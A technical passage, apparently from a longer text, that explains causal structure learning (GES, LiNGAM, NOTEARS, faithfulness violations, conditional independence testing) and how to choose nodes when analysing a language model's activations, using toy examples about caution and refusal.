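The chain, the fork and the reversed chain all need five numbers and fit the data equally well, so their scores tie. Greedy equivalence search (GES) moves between equivalence classes of such tied graphs instead of between single graphs. It starts with no links and repeatedly makes the insertion that raises the score most. When no insertion raises the score, it deletes links in the same way. With enough data, adding X → Y raises the score if X and Y are dependent given the current parents of Y, and lowers it if they are independent. The score therefore gives the same information as an independence test, and with unlimited data GES finds the true class under nearly the same assumptions as PC.

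With limited data, GES tends to add links that do not belong. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025), in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, attribute this to always taking the best-scoring step. They simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 records each from a four-variable graph in which X₁ and Y are independent given Z. From a state where only Y and Z were linked, the best-scoring step in 31 of the 100 datasets was to add a direct link between X₁ and Y.

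Ejaz and Bareinboim's revision uses evidence that GES ignores. The same link can be inserted in several ways, depending on the directions of the links around it. If any of these insertions lowers the score, the two variables are probably independent given some set of other variables, and the revised algorithm doesn't link them at that step. On simulated data, this made the search up to ten times as fast and cut errors by up to half. For graphs with 150 variables and about 300 links, the more accurate of two versions made about 30 errors on average from 10,000 records. PC was fast but less accurate than even the original GES. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that one version finds the true equivalence class given unlimited data, but they have only a partial proof for the more accurate version. Both versions can also use an expert's guesses about the links to decide which insertions to try first.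 A wrong guess does no lasting harm because an insertion must still raise the score.

A single best graph hides how close the runners-up were. Bayesian structure learning instead assigns a probability to every graph G, given the data D:

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) · P(G)

P(G) is the probability of the graph before seeing the data, and P(D | G) averages the fit over all the probability tables the graph could have. (Koski and Noble point out in *A Review of Bayesian Networks and Structure Learning* (2012) that the term "Bayesian network" refers only to the use of Bayes' rule inside a network and does not imply this approach.) The probability of an arrow given the data is the total probability of the graphs that contain it. Since there are too many graphs to add up, a common method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly from graph to graph, visiting each one in proportion to its probability.

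These probabilities can mislead when graphs are equivalent. If the chain, the fork and the reversed chain start with equal probability, and the priors on their tables don't favor any of them either, a large dataset leaves each with a probability of one third. The arrow C → R occurs in two of the three, so its probability is two thirds. That number comes entirely from counting each graph once, so it is not evidence that caution causes refusal.

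### What the noise can reveal

Independence tests cannot distinguish X → Y from Y → X when only two variables are available. Doing so requires an assumption about how the cause produces the effect. Glymour and colleagues review several such assumptions, all of which require the noise to be independent of the cause. In the two-variable case, they also require that X and Y have no hidden common cause.

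LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, assumes that

Y = bX + ε

where ε is independent of X and at most one of the two has a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let X and ε each be a fair coin flip worth +1 or −1, and let b = 1. If we predict Y from X by a straight line, the best slope is 1 and the error is ε, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best slope is 1/2 and the error is

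X − Y/2 = (X − ε)/2

When Y is 2 or −2, the two flips agree and the error is 0. When Y is 0, they differ and the error is +1 or −1. The error is uncorrelated with Y, but its size depends on Y. Only the true direction leaves an error that is independent of the supposed cause.

The general argument uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If we predict X from Y, which is the wrong direction, Y and the prediction error are both weighted sums of X and ε with nonzero weights. By the theorem, two such sums can be independent only if X and ε are both Gaussian.

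The method therefore fails in the linear-Gaussian case. If X and ε are both Gaussian, the error of the backward prediction is Gaussian too, and because it is uncorrelated with Y, it is also independent of Y. Both directions then fit equally well, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Glymour and colleagues argue that exact Gaussians should be rare in linear systems, because a sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian only if every one of them is. But sums of many small influences are close to Gaussian, and the closer they are, the more data the method needs to find the direction.

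Additive noise models replace the straight line with a curve, Y = f(X) + ε. The direction can then usually be identified even with Gaussian noise. If the curve is steep in some places and nearly flat in others, the vertical spread of points around it is the same everywhere, because ε does not depend on X, but the horizontal spread is wider where the curve is flatter. An equation that produces X from Y therefore cannot have noise independent of Y. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so identifying the direction in the linear case requires non-Gaussian variables.

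These methods work only if the equations are restricted. If f can be any function of the cause and the noise, an independent noise term can be constructed in either direction, so the two directions can't be told apart. If the restriction is wrong, the answer may be misleading. Yes-or-no variables are also difficult unless the exact form of the mechanism is known, so these methods offer little help with a log that records only whether a remark, a caution or a refusal occurred.

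In linear-Gaussian models, the whole graph is identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance or their variances are known. But the learned graph then depends on the units of measurement.

### Learning a graph by gradient descent

NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the search over graphs into a problem of adjusting continuous numbers. It represents a linear model of d variables by a d × d matrix W, whose entry in row i and column j is the strength of the arrow from i to j. An entry of zero means no arrow. The method minimises the squared error of predicting every variable from its parents, plus a penalty on the sizes of the entries. It does so under the condition

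h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

Here W ∘ W is W with every entry squared, exp is the matrix exponential, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

The condition holds exactly when the graph has no cycles. Writing M for W ∘ W and expanding the exponential gives

h(W) = tr(M) + tr(M²)/2! + tr(M³)/3! + …

The diagonal of Mᵏ adds up the strengths of all routes that follow k arrows and return to their starting point. Squaring the entries made every strength positive or zero, so the terms cannot cancel, and h is zero only if no such route exists. For two variables with arrows of strength a and b in opposite directions, h equals 2·cosh(ab) − 2. This is zero when either arrow is missing, and about 1.09 when both have strength 1. Because h changes smoothly with W, standard optimisation methods can push it to zero.

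The method is not guaranteed to find the true equivalence class, even with unlimited data, and reports of its accuracy differ. In early simulations, it recovered graphs very close to the true ones. But when Ejaz and Bareinboim compared equivalence classes, they found that it made about 125 errors on average in graphs with 100 variables and about 200 links, far more than GES did.

### A benchmark that sorting can solve

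Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found an explanation for the early success. Suppose variables A and B have correlation ρ. The total squared error of the graph A → B is Var(A) + (1 − ρ²) · Var(B), since A has no parent to predict it. For B → A, the two variances swap places. The first error minus the second is ρ² · (Var(A) − Var(B)), so minimising squared error always draws the arrow from the variable with less variance to the one with more. If A is a weight, recording it in grams instead of kilograms multiplies its variance by a million and can reverse the arrow.

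In simulations, sorting variables from lowest to highest variance usually gives the right causal order. Each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. Reisach and colleagues measure this tendency by varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is chance. With settings like those in common benchmarks, average varsortability exceeded 0.94 for linear models and 0.71 for the non-linear ones they examined.

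Reisach and colleagues then wrote a deliberately simple algorithm, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance, predicts each from those before it, and keeps the useful predictors as parents. On simulated graphs with 10 to 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and a related method called GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to have variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse, and neither it nor GOLEM recovered the true graph or its equivalence class. Sorting by variance also helped in non-linear simulations. On one type of random graph, a measure of wrong predictions about interventions was 7.6 with sorting, compared with 59.5 for a random order. On a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57. Success on the simulations was therefore weak evidence that these methods would work on real data. This objection does not apply to PC, the standard form of GES or the later version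 of LiNGAM, because they do not depend on the scale of the variables.

Rescaling the finished data does not remove every clue to the direction of the arrows. In a chain where every arrow has strength 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82, 0.87 and so on, and rescaling does not change them. Because they rise along the chain, one can guess its direction, even though both directions imply the same independences.

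Designers of later benchmarks tried to remove such patterns. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) rescales each variable during the simulation, before it influences the next one. This removes the variance pattern and, in sparse graphs, most of a related pattern in R², the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain. But Herman and Wahl (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, note that the R² pattern reappears in reverse on denser graphs. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) introduces another sorting criterion, whose score ranged from 0.5 to 0.96 on graphs from real applications.

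Another response is to test algorithms on real systems with known causes. *CausalArena* (2026) lists several such benchmarks, including Causal Chambers, which uses physical devices that researchers can manipulate, and CausalRivers, which uses measurements from rivers.

*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) questions whether benchmarks should remove sortability. If some real data have it, as a 2025 study by Lohse and Wahl suggests, an investigator could openly assume it and use it to find the causal order. But the assumption is hard to justify for a particular dataset. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far each throw lands from the target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

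### How hard is the search?

Finding the graph with the best score is NP-hard. An algorithm that always found it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, would also yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known. GES can take exponential time because a single step can require comparing exponentially many insertions.

Exact methods exist for small graphs. In any DAG, at least one variable has no children. The best graph on a set of variables therefore consists of such a variable with its best parents, and the best graph on the rest. An algorithm can work from small sets to large ones, storing the best result for each. For n variables it has to cover 2ⁿ sets, which is about a million for 20 variables and 10¹⁵ for 50.

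Knowing in advance which links are possible helps only in some cases. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Exact Bayesian Structure Learning* (2012) proves that exact learning takes polynomial time if the possible links form a network close enough to a tree. Without that condition, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, even when each variable has at most four possible neighbours.

Researchers have also proved more precise lower bounds for many hard problems by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2ᶜⁿ for n variables and some constant c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*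 (2026) gave another. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, including any for structure learning, are therefore no longer supported.

Those bounds may still be true, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He adds that the new algorithm does not improve on the best method for the travelling salesman problem, which still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables for the new algorithm to help. Structure learning is still NP-hard, because that result never depended on the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open. OpenAI's algorithm also does not make any practical search faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to trying every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

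## When do the independences in the data mislead?

PC and GES treat an independence in the data as a sign that two variables have no direct link. That inference depends on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence comes from the graph rather than from coincidence or determinism. Faithfulness can fail even when one variable strongly affects another, and some common kinds of system are designed in a way that violates it.

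### Effects that cancel

Suppose three variables follow these equations, with independent noise terms ε₁ and ε₂:

Y = 0.8X + ε₁

Z = 0.5Y − 0.4X + ε₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Z = 0.5(0.8X + ε₁) − 0.4X + ε₂ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂

X affects Z directly and through Y, but the two effects cancel, so X and Z are independent. PC deletes the link between them in its first round of tests. Because it separated them without conditioning on Y, it marks Y as a collider and returns X → Y ← Z. This graph omits the arrow from X to Z and reverses the arrow from Y to Z. Anyone relying on it would expect changing Y to have no effect on Z, but raising Y by 1 raises Z by 0.5.

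Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, recall an example that Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pill and thrombosis would be uncorrelated. A structure learning algorithm could then choose a wrong graph that implies exactly the independences that hold, and more data would not expose the mistake.

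Cancellation along a longer route can sometimes be detected. If the indirect route is X → Y → W → Z, PC finds the links X–Y, Y–W and W–Z, and its tests show that neither Y nor W is a collider. X and Z should then be dependent, but they are not, so no DAG fits all the results. Self-repair in language models hides effects in a similar way, because later parts of the network offset the removal of an earlier part.

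### Variables that determine one another

Suppose a classifier gives each message a risk score X, software raises a flag Y whenever the score exceeds 0.5, and flagged messages are more likely to get a human review Z. The graph is X → Y → Z. PC correctly deletes the link between score and review, because they are independent given the flag. But PC also tests whether the flag and the review are independent given the score. They are, because the score determines the flag, so the flag adds no information about the review. PC therefore deletes that link too, which leaves the review unconnected to anything even though flags cause reviews.

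An investigator could notice this error, because the graph wrongly implies that flagged and unflagged messages get reviewed equally often. Avoiding it requires knowing which variables determine which. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, met this problem when combining datasets such as records of river flow from different catchments. A label for the catchment can stand in for features that nobody measured, but it also determines the measured ones, such as altitude. Their algorithm first searches for links between the measured features and the flow, and then for any influence of the label that those features do not explain. The activations of a neural network pose the same problem, because each layer is a function of the one before.

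### Causes that work only in combination

Suppose an assistant tends to refuse when a prompt's language differs from the account's language setting. Half of the prompts are in English and half in French, the settings are split the same way, and prompt language is independent of the setting. The assistant refuses 90 percent of mismatched prompts and 10 percent of matched ones. Its refusal rate is then 50 percent for prompts in either language and 50 percent under either setting.

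Every pair of variables is independent, so PC deletes all three links at once. GES also misses them, because with enough data, adding any single arrow to the empty graph lowers the score. Yet the prompt and the setting together predict refusal very well. In this pattern, called exclusive-or (XOR), the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds.

Testing variables in groups of three would reveal the dependence but not its direction. Marx and colleagues prove that one of the three variables must be a collider between the other two. The data cannot show which one, because refusal and prompt language together predict the setting as well as the setting and prompt language together predict refusal.

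### Control

A good controller makes the quantity it controls nearly independent of the causes acting on it. Suppose a heating system measures the outdoor temperature and compensates for it. Let O be the deviation of the outdoor temperature from its average, H the warming that the heating adds relative to its own average, and R the deviation of the room from its target, all in degrees:

H = −O + η

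R = O + H + ε = η + ε

Here η is the controller's error and ε covers other influences, such as people opening doors. Let the standard deviations be 5 for O, 0.1 for η and 0.5 for ε. The room temperature is then independent of the outdoor temperature, and its correlation with the heating is only 0.004. An investigator would need about half a million readings for an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation at the 5 percent significance level. With fewer readings, PC would probably link the outdoor temperature to the heating and leave the room temperature unconnected to both. But if someone switched the heating off, the room temperature would fall with the outdoor temperature.

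The dependence is easier to see among readings with the same outdoor temperature, where the correlation between heating and room temperature is about 0.2. About 200 readings would be enough to detect it. But PC has usually deleted the link before it runs this test, and even this correlation gets weaker as the controller gets better.

An ordinary thermostat responds to the room instead of the weather. Let e be the target minus the room temperature, and suppose the controller changes the heating at a rate proportional to this error, so dH/dt = k·e. The average of H·e from time 0 to time T is

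(H(T)² − H(0)²) / 2kT

Because the heating has a limited range, this average and the average of e both approach zero as T grows. The heating and the room temperature are therefore uncorrelated in a long record for any positive k. The computer scientist Richard Kennaway has argued from such systems that control violates faithfulness robustly, because part of what a controller does is keep the correlation near zero, even when the parameters change.

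A more detailed record can reveal the dependence. In the thermostat, the error at each moment exactly predicts how fast the heating is changing, so an investigator who records changes at short intervals will find a strong relation. Turning the dial or disabling the controller would also reveal it. Neither method helps someone who has only daily averages from a well-heated building. Similarly, if a company keeps adjusting a safety filter to hold the share of refused requests constant, its records may show no relation between the filter's strength and the share of refusals.

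### Are violations too rare to matter?

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact violations have measure zero. If the coefficients in the first example were drawn from a continuous distribution, the two effects would have zero probability of cancelling exactly. Likewise, if 60 percent of prompts were in English, the assistant would refuse 42 percent of requests under the English setting and 58 percent under the French one, so a link between the setting and refusal would appear.

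This defence assumes that nothing pushes the parameters towards values that violate faithfulness. But engineers choose a controller's settings so that effects cancel, and they write software in which one variable determines another. Evaluators often balance a test set deliberately, which produces the even splits that hide an exclusive-or relation. Lin and Zhang (2018) also object, in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, that infinitely many assumptions fail only on a set of measure zero, so this property cannot justify adopting faithfulness in particular.

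Near-violations of faithfulness matter even when exact violations can be ignored, because a limited dataset does not distinguish a very weak dependence from none. In *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) measured how common near-violations are in linear models with Gaussian noise of equal variance and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They counted a model as a near-violation if at least one pair of variables that the graph leaves connected had a correlation, or a partial correlation given some other variables, with absolute value at most λ.

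For three variables with all three links, their bound puts this share at no less than 1 − (1 − λ)⁴, or 34 percent when λ is 0.1. For ten variables with an average of two neighbours each, they estimated the share by simulation. The second column below gives the number of records at which a correlation of size λ is two standard errors from zero.

| λ | Records needed | Three variables, all linked | Ten variables, sparse |
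|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | at least 34% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | at least 4% | about 90% |
| 0.001 | 4 million | at least 0.4% | about 70% |

With ten variables, even four million records would usually leave some dependence too weak to detect reliably. Missing one dependence doesn't necessarily ruin the whole graph, and PC does not run every test. But when Uhler and colleagues counted only the tests that matter for finding links, the share of cases with such a weak dependence fell only slightly.

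Strong causes can also produce near-violations, because their effects along different paths can cancel. When Uhler and colleagues excluded small coefficients, the share of near-violations dropped sharply for trees, in which only one path joins any two variables, but hardly changed for graphs with many loops. The figures also depend on the uniform distribution of coefficients. More weight near zero would give more near-violations, and more weight near −1 and 1 would give fewer.

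Near-violations can also occur together. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing*, point out that weakening the first arrow of a chain A → B → C brings A closer to independence from both B and C. In other graphs, a change that weakens one dependence strengthens another. One small accident in the data may therefore cause several wrong links in a learned graph, so the number of errors is a poor measure of how far the data were from the truth.

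### Why no sample size is large enough

Under faithfulness, PC's probability of error goes to zero for each possible distribution as the data grow. Statisticians call this pointwise consistency. How fast the probability falls depends on the distribution, which the investigator doesn't know. Uniform consistency is stronger because it requires that, for any tolerable probability of error, one sample size is enough for every distribution the assumptions allow.

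Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, report an impossibility result by Robins and colleagues. If the time order of the variables is unknown or there may be hidden confounders, no informative test of a nonzero causal effect is uniformly consistent under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions alone. (The Markov assumption is that every independence implied by the graph holds in the data.)

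Their example starts with the graph that PC recovered completely in the previous section, A → C ← B with C → D. In a second graph, A and B each cause both C and D, and D causes C, so C has no effect on D. But one can choose the second graph's coefficients so that A and B are almost independent of D given C, as they would be in the first graph. For any number of records, some choice of coefficients would make the second graph produce nearly the same data as the first. The estimated effect of C on D could then be large when the true effect is zero.

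Knowing the order of the variables removes much of the difficulty. Each possible arrow then corresponds to one coefficient, which ordinary regression can estimate, as Uhler and colleagues note for their three-variable example. Cancellation does no harm, because the order gives each arrow's direction, which would otherwise have to be inferred from independences elsewhere in the graph. In the first example of this section, knowing that X comes before Y and Y before Z would be enough to recover all three arrows.

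### Strengthening or weakening the assumption

Zhang and Spirtes restore uniform consistency for the unmodified PC algorithm by assuming that near-violations of faithfulness don't occur. If the graph allows a correlation or partial correlation to be nonzero, their λ-strong-faithfulness assumption requires its absolute value to exceed λ. But as the table above shows, with λ = 0.01 this assumption excludes about 90 percent of the simulated ten-variable models.

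Zhang and Spirtes also propose a milder assumption, that a small correlation or partial correlation between two variables means a small direct effect. It allows weak arrows but excludes strong effects that nearly cancel. They suggest that social scientists implicitly assume something like this when they drop statistically insignificant variables from a regression and interpret the rest causally. Under this assumption, a modified algorithm can be uniformly consistent, but it must sometimes return "no conclusion" when the arrows it uses to infer direction are too weak.

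Other researchers make a weaker assumption than faithfulness, such as frugality, which selects the graph with the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the Markov condition. For the assistant with the language setting, frugality correctly selects a graph with two arrows instead of none, but it cannot determine which of the three possible colliders is right. In the example of cancelling effects, it selects the wrong graph, because X → Y ← Z has two arrows and the true graph has three.

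Marx and colleagues propose 2-adjacency faithfulness, which roughly requires each link to show up either as a dependence between its two variables or as a dependence that involves a third. This assumption covers exclusive-or relations. Marx and colleagues also give a rule that can sometimes find the collider when the three variables belong to a larger graph. The assumption can still fail when a relation appears only among four or more variables.

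A still weaker condition requires only that the true graph would violate the Markov condition if any arrow were removed. This is enough for the additive-noise methods of the previous section, which use the shape of the noise to find the directions of arrows. These methods can therefore handle some cancelling paths if their own assumptions about the equations are correct.

Lin and Zhang study what a method can achieve without assuming faithfulness or any substitute for it. No method can find the right equivalence class in every case, because very different graphs can produce the same distribution. They prove that a method can still find it for almost all causal Bayesian networks, in a precise topological sense, and that its probability of error can stay low under small changes in the distribution. Any method that meets their full standard must fail whenever another graph implies all the independences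 that the true graph does, plus others that also hold in the distribution.

The cancelling example is such a case. The true graph has every possible link and implies no independences, but X → Y ← Z implies the one that holds in the data. A method that meets Lin and Zhang's standard will therefore get this example wrong. Their theorem justifies acting as if such cases did not occur, because a method must get them wrong to perform well elsewhere, but it gives no reason to believe that a particular dataset is free of them.

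### Testing independence is hard in itself

Establishing an independence from data is also difficult when the conditioning variable is continuous. In the refusal example, C recorded whether the model was cautious, but measuring caution from activations would more naturally give a continuous score Z. Two conversations would almost never have exactly the same score, so to test whether remarks and refusals are independent given Z, an investigator must assume something about how they vary with Z.

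Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a test of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous Z has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent for every continuous distribution in which this independence holds. Then the test detects dependence at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the true distribution and however large the sample, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random in 5 percent of cases.

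The proof starts with a distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, then hides X inside Z by rounding Z to many decimal places and writing the digits of X after the last of them. The new Z is almost equal to the old one, but X can be read from it, so X adds nothing about Y once the new Z is known. X and Y are now conditionally independent, although the data look practically the same. A test that usually detected the original dependence would therefore usually report dependence here too, which would be a false alarm. The full proof adds a little noise to keep the distribution continuous and handles tests with more complicated rejection rules.

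The theorem does not apply when Z takes only a few values, because the investigator can then test for independence separately at each value. For continuous Z, the investigator can construct a valid test if the distribution of X given Z is known. A more practical assumption is that regression can predict X and Y from Z accurately enough. Shah and Peters's test, the generalised covariance measure, predicts X and Y from Z and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It controls false alarms in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records, and some milder conditions hold.

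In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests often fail on real data for reasons other than hidden digits. For a widely used family of tests based on kernels, which measure the similarity of data points, they trace the failures to regression error, meaning errors in predicting the two variables from Z. They prove that if the true predictions were known, a test in this family could control false alarms and detect any fixed dependence given enough data.

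Regression errors can make the test report a dependence that doesn't exist. Suppose both regressions miss the same bend in the data, leaving an error of 0.2 standard deviations of the noise in each. The product of the prediction errors then averages 0.04 even if X and Y are independent given Z. With 100 records, the standard error is about 0.1, so an average of 0.04 is well within chance. With 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.01, so the test will almost certainly report a dependence. Collecting more data makes this false alarm more likely unless the regressions also improve.

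He and colleagues also found a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting real dependence. The generalised covariance measure averages over all values of Z, so it misses a relation that is positive for some values and negative for others. A kernel test can look for dependence within narrower ranges of Z, and He and colleagues devised a way to choose the range that gives the strongest signal. In a simulation with only 200 records for the regressions, this choice tended to pick up regression errors instead of real dependence. With 1,000 records, false alarms stayed under control. PC keeps a wrong link after a false alarm and removes a correct one after a missed dependence.

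### Can neural networks learn the graph?

Later methods that build on NOTEARS represent the equations with neural networks, so they can learn nonlinear relations as well as linear ones. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested how well such methods work on data that meet their stated assumptions. They generated 90 datasets from five-variable graphs, using small, randomly initialised neural networks as the true equations and adding Gaussian noise.

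They first removed the search problem by scoring every DAG on five variables, using separate networks trained for each variable and each possible set of parents. The networks had the same design as those that had produced the data, so any remaining errors should come mostly from the limited number of records. With 250 records, the procedure found the right equivalence class for 26 of the 90 datasets. This rose to 34 with 2,500 records and 35 with 8,000. At 8,000 records, it still got almost a quarter of the links wrong on average.

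In ten further datasets, the researchers counted the graphs that scored significantly better than the true one. The average fell from 45.5 with 800 records to 1.3 with 8,000, so more data still improved the scoring even though the number of graphs recovered had almost stopped rising.

Olko and colleagues then compared four published methods on 30 graphs of each size, tuning them all the same way. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links found. A score of 1 means the method found the right equivalence class.

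| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCDI | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| BayesDAG | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| DiBS | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| SDCD | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Olko and colleagues write that all the methods got more than half of the links wrong, which is hard to reconcile with scores of 0.85 and 0.73. But no method did well at every size, and more data did not reliably help. On ten-variable graphs, DCDI stopped improving at about 250 records and DiBS at about 800.

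The researchers tested whether near-violations were responsible by estimating, for each of 90 ten-variable distributions, the λ that best separated true independences from dependences. Distributions with a larger λ tended to give fewer errors (rank correlation −0.46). This supports their claim that near-violations limit the methods, but a small λ can also mean that some causes are weak, which would make learning harder under any assumption. They conclude that the field needs a new approach rather than better networks. Their evidence comes from passive data with randomly generated equations, and they acknowledge that real systems may behave differently and that experiments might help.

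### Weaker faithfulness in practice

In *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (October 2026), Hourican and Quax tried to build the weaker assumptions into working algorithms. Their main test used an exclusive-or relation like the one between prompt language, account setting and refusal, with a fourth variable that copied the outcome imperfectly. An algorithm that tests links one at a time may drop a cause from its list of candidates early on, because one cause alone carries no information about the outcome even when the copy is known. It may also delete the link between the cause and the outcome later, because the two are independent when tested without conditioning on anything.

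Hourican and Quax changed both stages. Before dropping a candidate, their algorithm checks whether conditioning on one more variable restores the dependence. Later, it protects a pair of links if the two causes together give at least 0.3 bits more information about the outcome than they do separately. With 10,000 records, neither change alone recovered both causes in any of 20 datasets, but using both changes did so in all 20. It also added about one false link per dataset. When noise reversed the outcome a quarter of the time, the extra information fell below 0.3 bits and the protection no longer helped.

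Even a perfect result of this kind would not determine which of three colliders is correct. A second algorithm therefore searches for every graph that satisfies the weaker assumptions. With 10,000 records and noise that reversed the outcome 10 percent of the time, its output included all three possible graphs in 42 of 50 datasets. When the noise reversed the outcome 49 percent of the time, making it almost pure noise, the output included all three in only 12. The weaker assumptions were a disadvantage on an ordinary four-variable chain, where faithfulness holds. PC found the right class for the chain in 49 of 50 datasets, while the second algorithm's output included the whole class in only 42.

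Size was a greater obstacle. The search finished for all 200 datasets with eight variables but found no acceptable graph for 149 of them. None of the 400 searches with twelve or twenty variables had finished when the researchers stopped them. They also tried the method on recordings from cultured nerve cells, sometimes adding artificial variables with known relations. None of these 740 searches produced an acceptable graph within its one-minute limit.

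## What should the nodes be when the system is a neural network?

The algorithms described so far take a list of variables as given. A neural network comes with no such list, and a poor choice of nodes can give a wrong graph even with perfect data.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of activations, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, using two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Neurons, in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), each compute one number and add that number times a fixed vector to the stream.

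Attention heads and neurons are natural candidates for nodes because engineers can point to them in the code. Directions in the residual stream are also candidates. For example, one direction might represent caution, so that the further the activations extend along it, the more cautiously the model responds. But there are infinitely many directions, and nothing in the code marks the important ones. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to choose a finite set of directions.

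### How the wrong nodes give the wrong graph

Suppose the chain T → C → R is correct, but caution has three levels: none, mild and strong. The model refuses 40 percent of requests when mildly cautious and 80 percent when strongly cautious. An investigator merges these two levels into one value, "cautious". Among cautious conversations, caution is strong in three quarters of those with a remark about a test and in one quarter of those without. The refusal rates are then 70 percent with a remark and 50 percent without, so T and R are dependent given the merged variable. PC therefore keeps a link between T and R, and the investigator wrongly concludes that the remark and refusal are connected by a route that bypasses caution.

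Merging can also hide a real dependence. If a cause raises one activation and lowers another by the same amount, it has no effect on their average. In *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) show the same problem with principal components, the directions along which data vary most. Keeping only the first component of each of two vectors hides a strong causal link between their second components. They suggest checking whether the independences among the merged variables match those among the original vectors, and adding detail to the merged variables until they do. Treating each whole vector as a node would avoid merging, but in a neural network it would give a graph of layers, which engineers already know.

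Mixing variables is harder to notice. Let c be caution and f the formality of a request, and suppose they are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Refusal depends only on caution, so r = c + ε, where ε is independent noise with variance 1. The investigator records two mixtures:

a₁ = (c + f)/√2 and a₂ = (c − f)/√2

These mixtures are also independent, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with r. PC therefore returns a₁ → r ← a₂, a graph with two causes of refusal. The graph fits the data perfectly and correctly predicts how changing a₁ affects r. But raising a₁ by 1 raises both caution and formality by 0.71, so an engineer can't use a₁ to raise caution alone.

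### Why unlabelled data do not reveal the hidden variables

Rotating a pair of independent Gaussians with equal variance always gives another such pair, so data on a₁ and a₂ alone cannot single out c and f. If the variables are non-Gaussian and the mixing is linear, independence is enough to find the original variables, for much the same reason LiNGAM can find the direction of an arrow. Independence is no longer enough if the mixing can be nonlinear.

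Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that any two continuous variables can be transformed into two independent ones. Their construction replaces the first variable with its percentile, and the second with its percentile among cases with the same value of the first. The second percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the value of the first variable, so the two new variables are independent. Starting with the other variable generally gives a different independent pair. Finding independent components is therefore no evidence that they produced the data. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for methods that try to separate the factors behind images. Without further assumptions, a model with the right factors and a model that thoroughly mixes them can produce exactly the same data.

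Causal representation learning looks for assumptions or extra data that remove this ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues write that the usual aim is to identify the hidden variables up to their order and scale, which typically requires observations under several interventions on them.

Sparse shift autoencoders use pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts, and learn from the difference between the two activation vectors. Suppose some pairs differ only in caution and others only in formality. The differences then lie along two lines in the plane of a₁ and a₂, which are the directions of c and f, and the method can find them without labels for which concept changed in each pair. But if caution and formality always rise together by equal amounts, every difference lies along a₁, and the method returns a mixture of the two. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic.

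A weaker guarantee would be to recover the concepts only up to an unknown linear mixture. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that this is not enough for steering (adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour), because each learned vector could change every concept at once. Undoing the mixture would require, for each concept, pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept.

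### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

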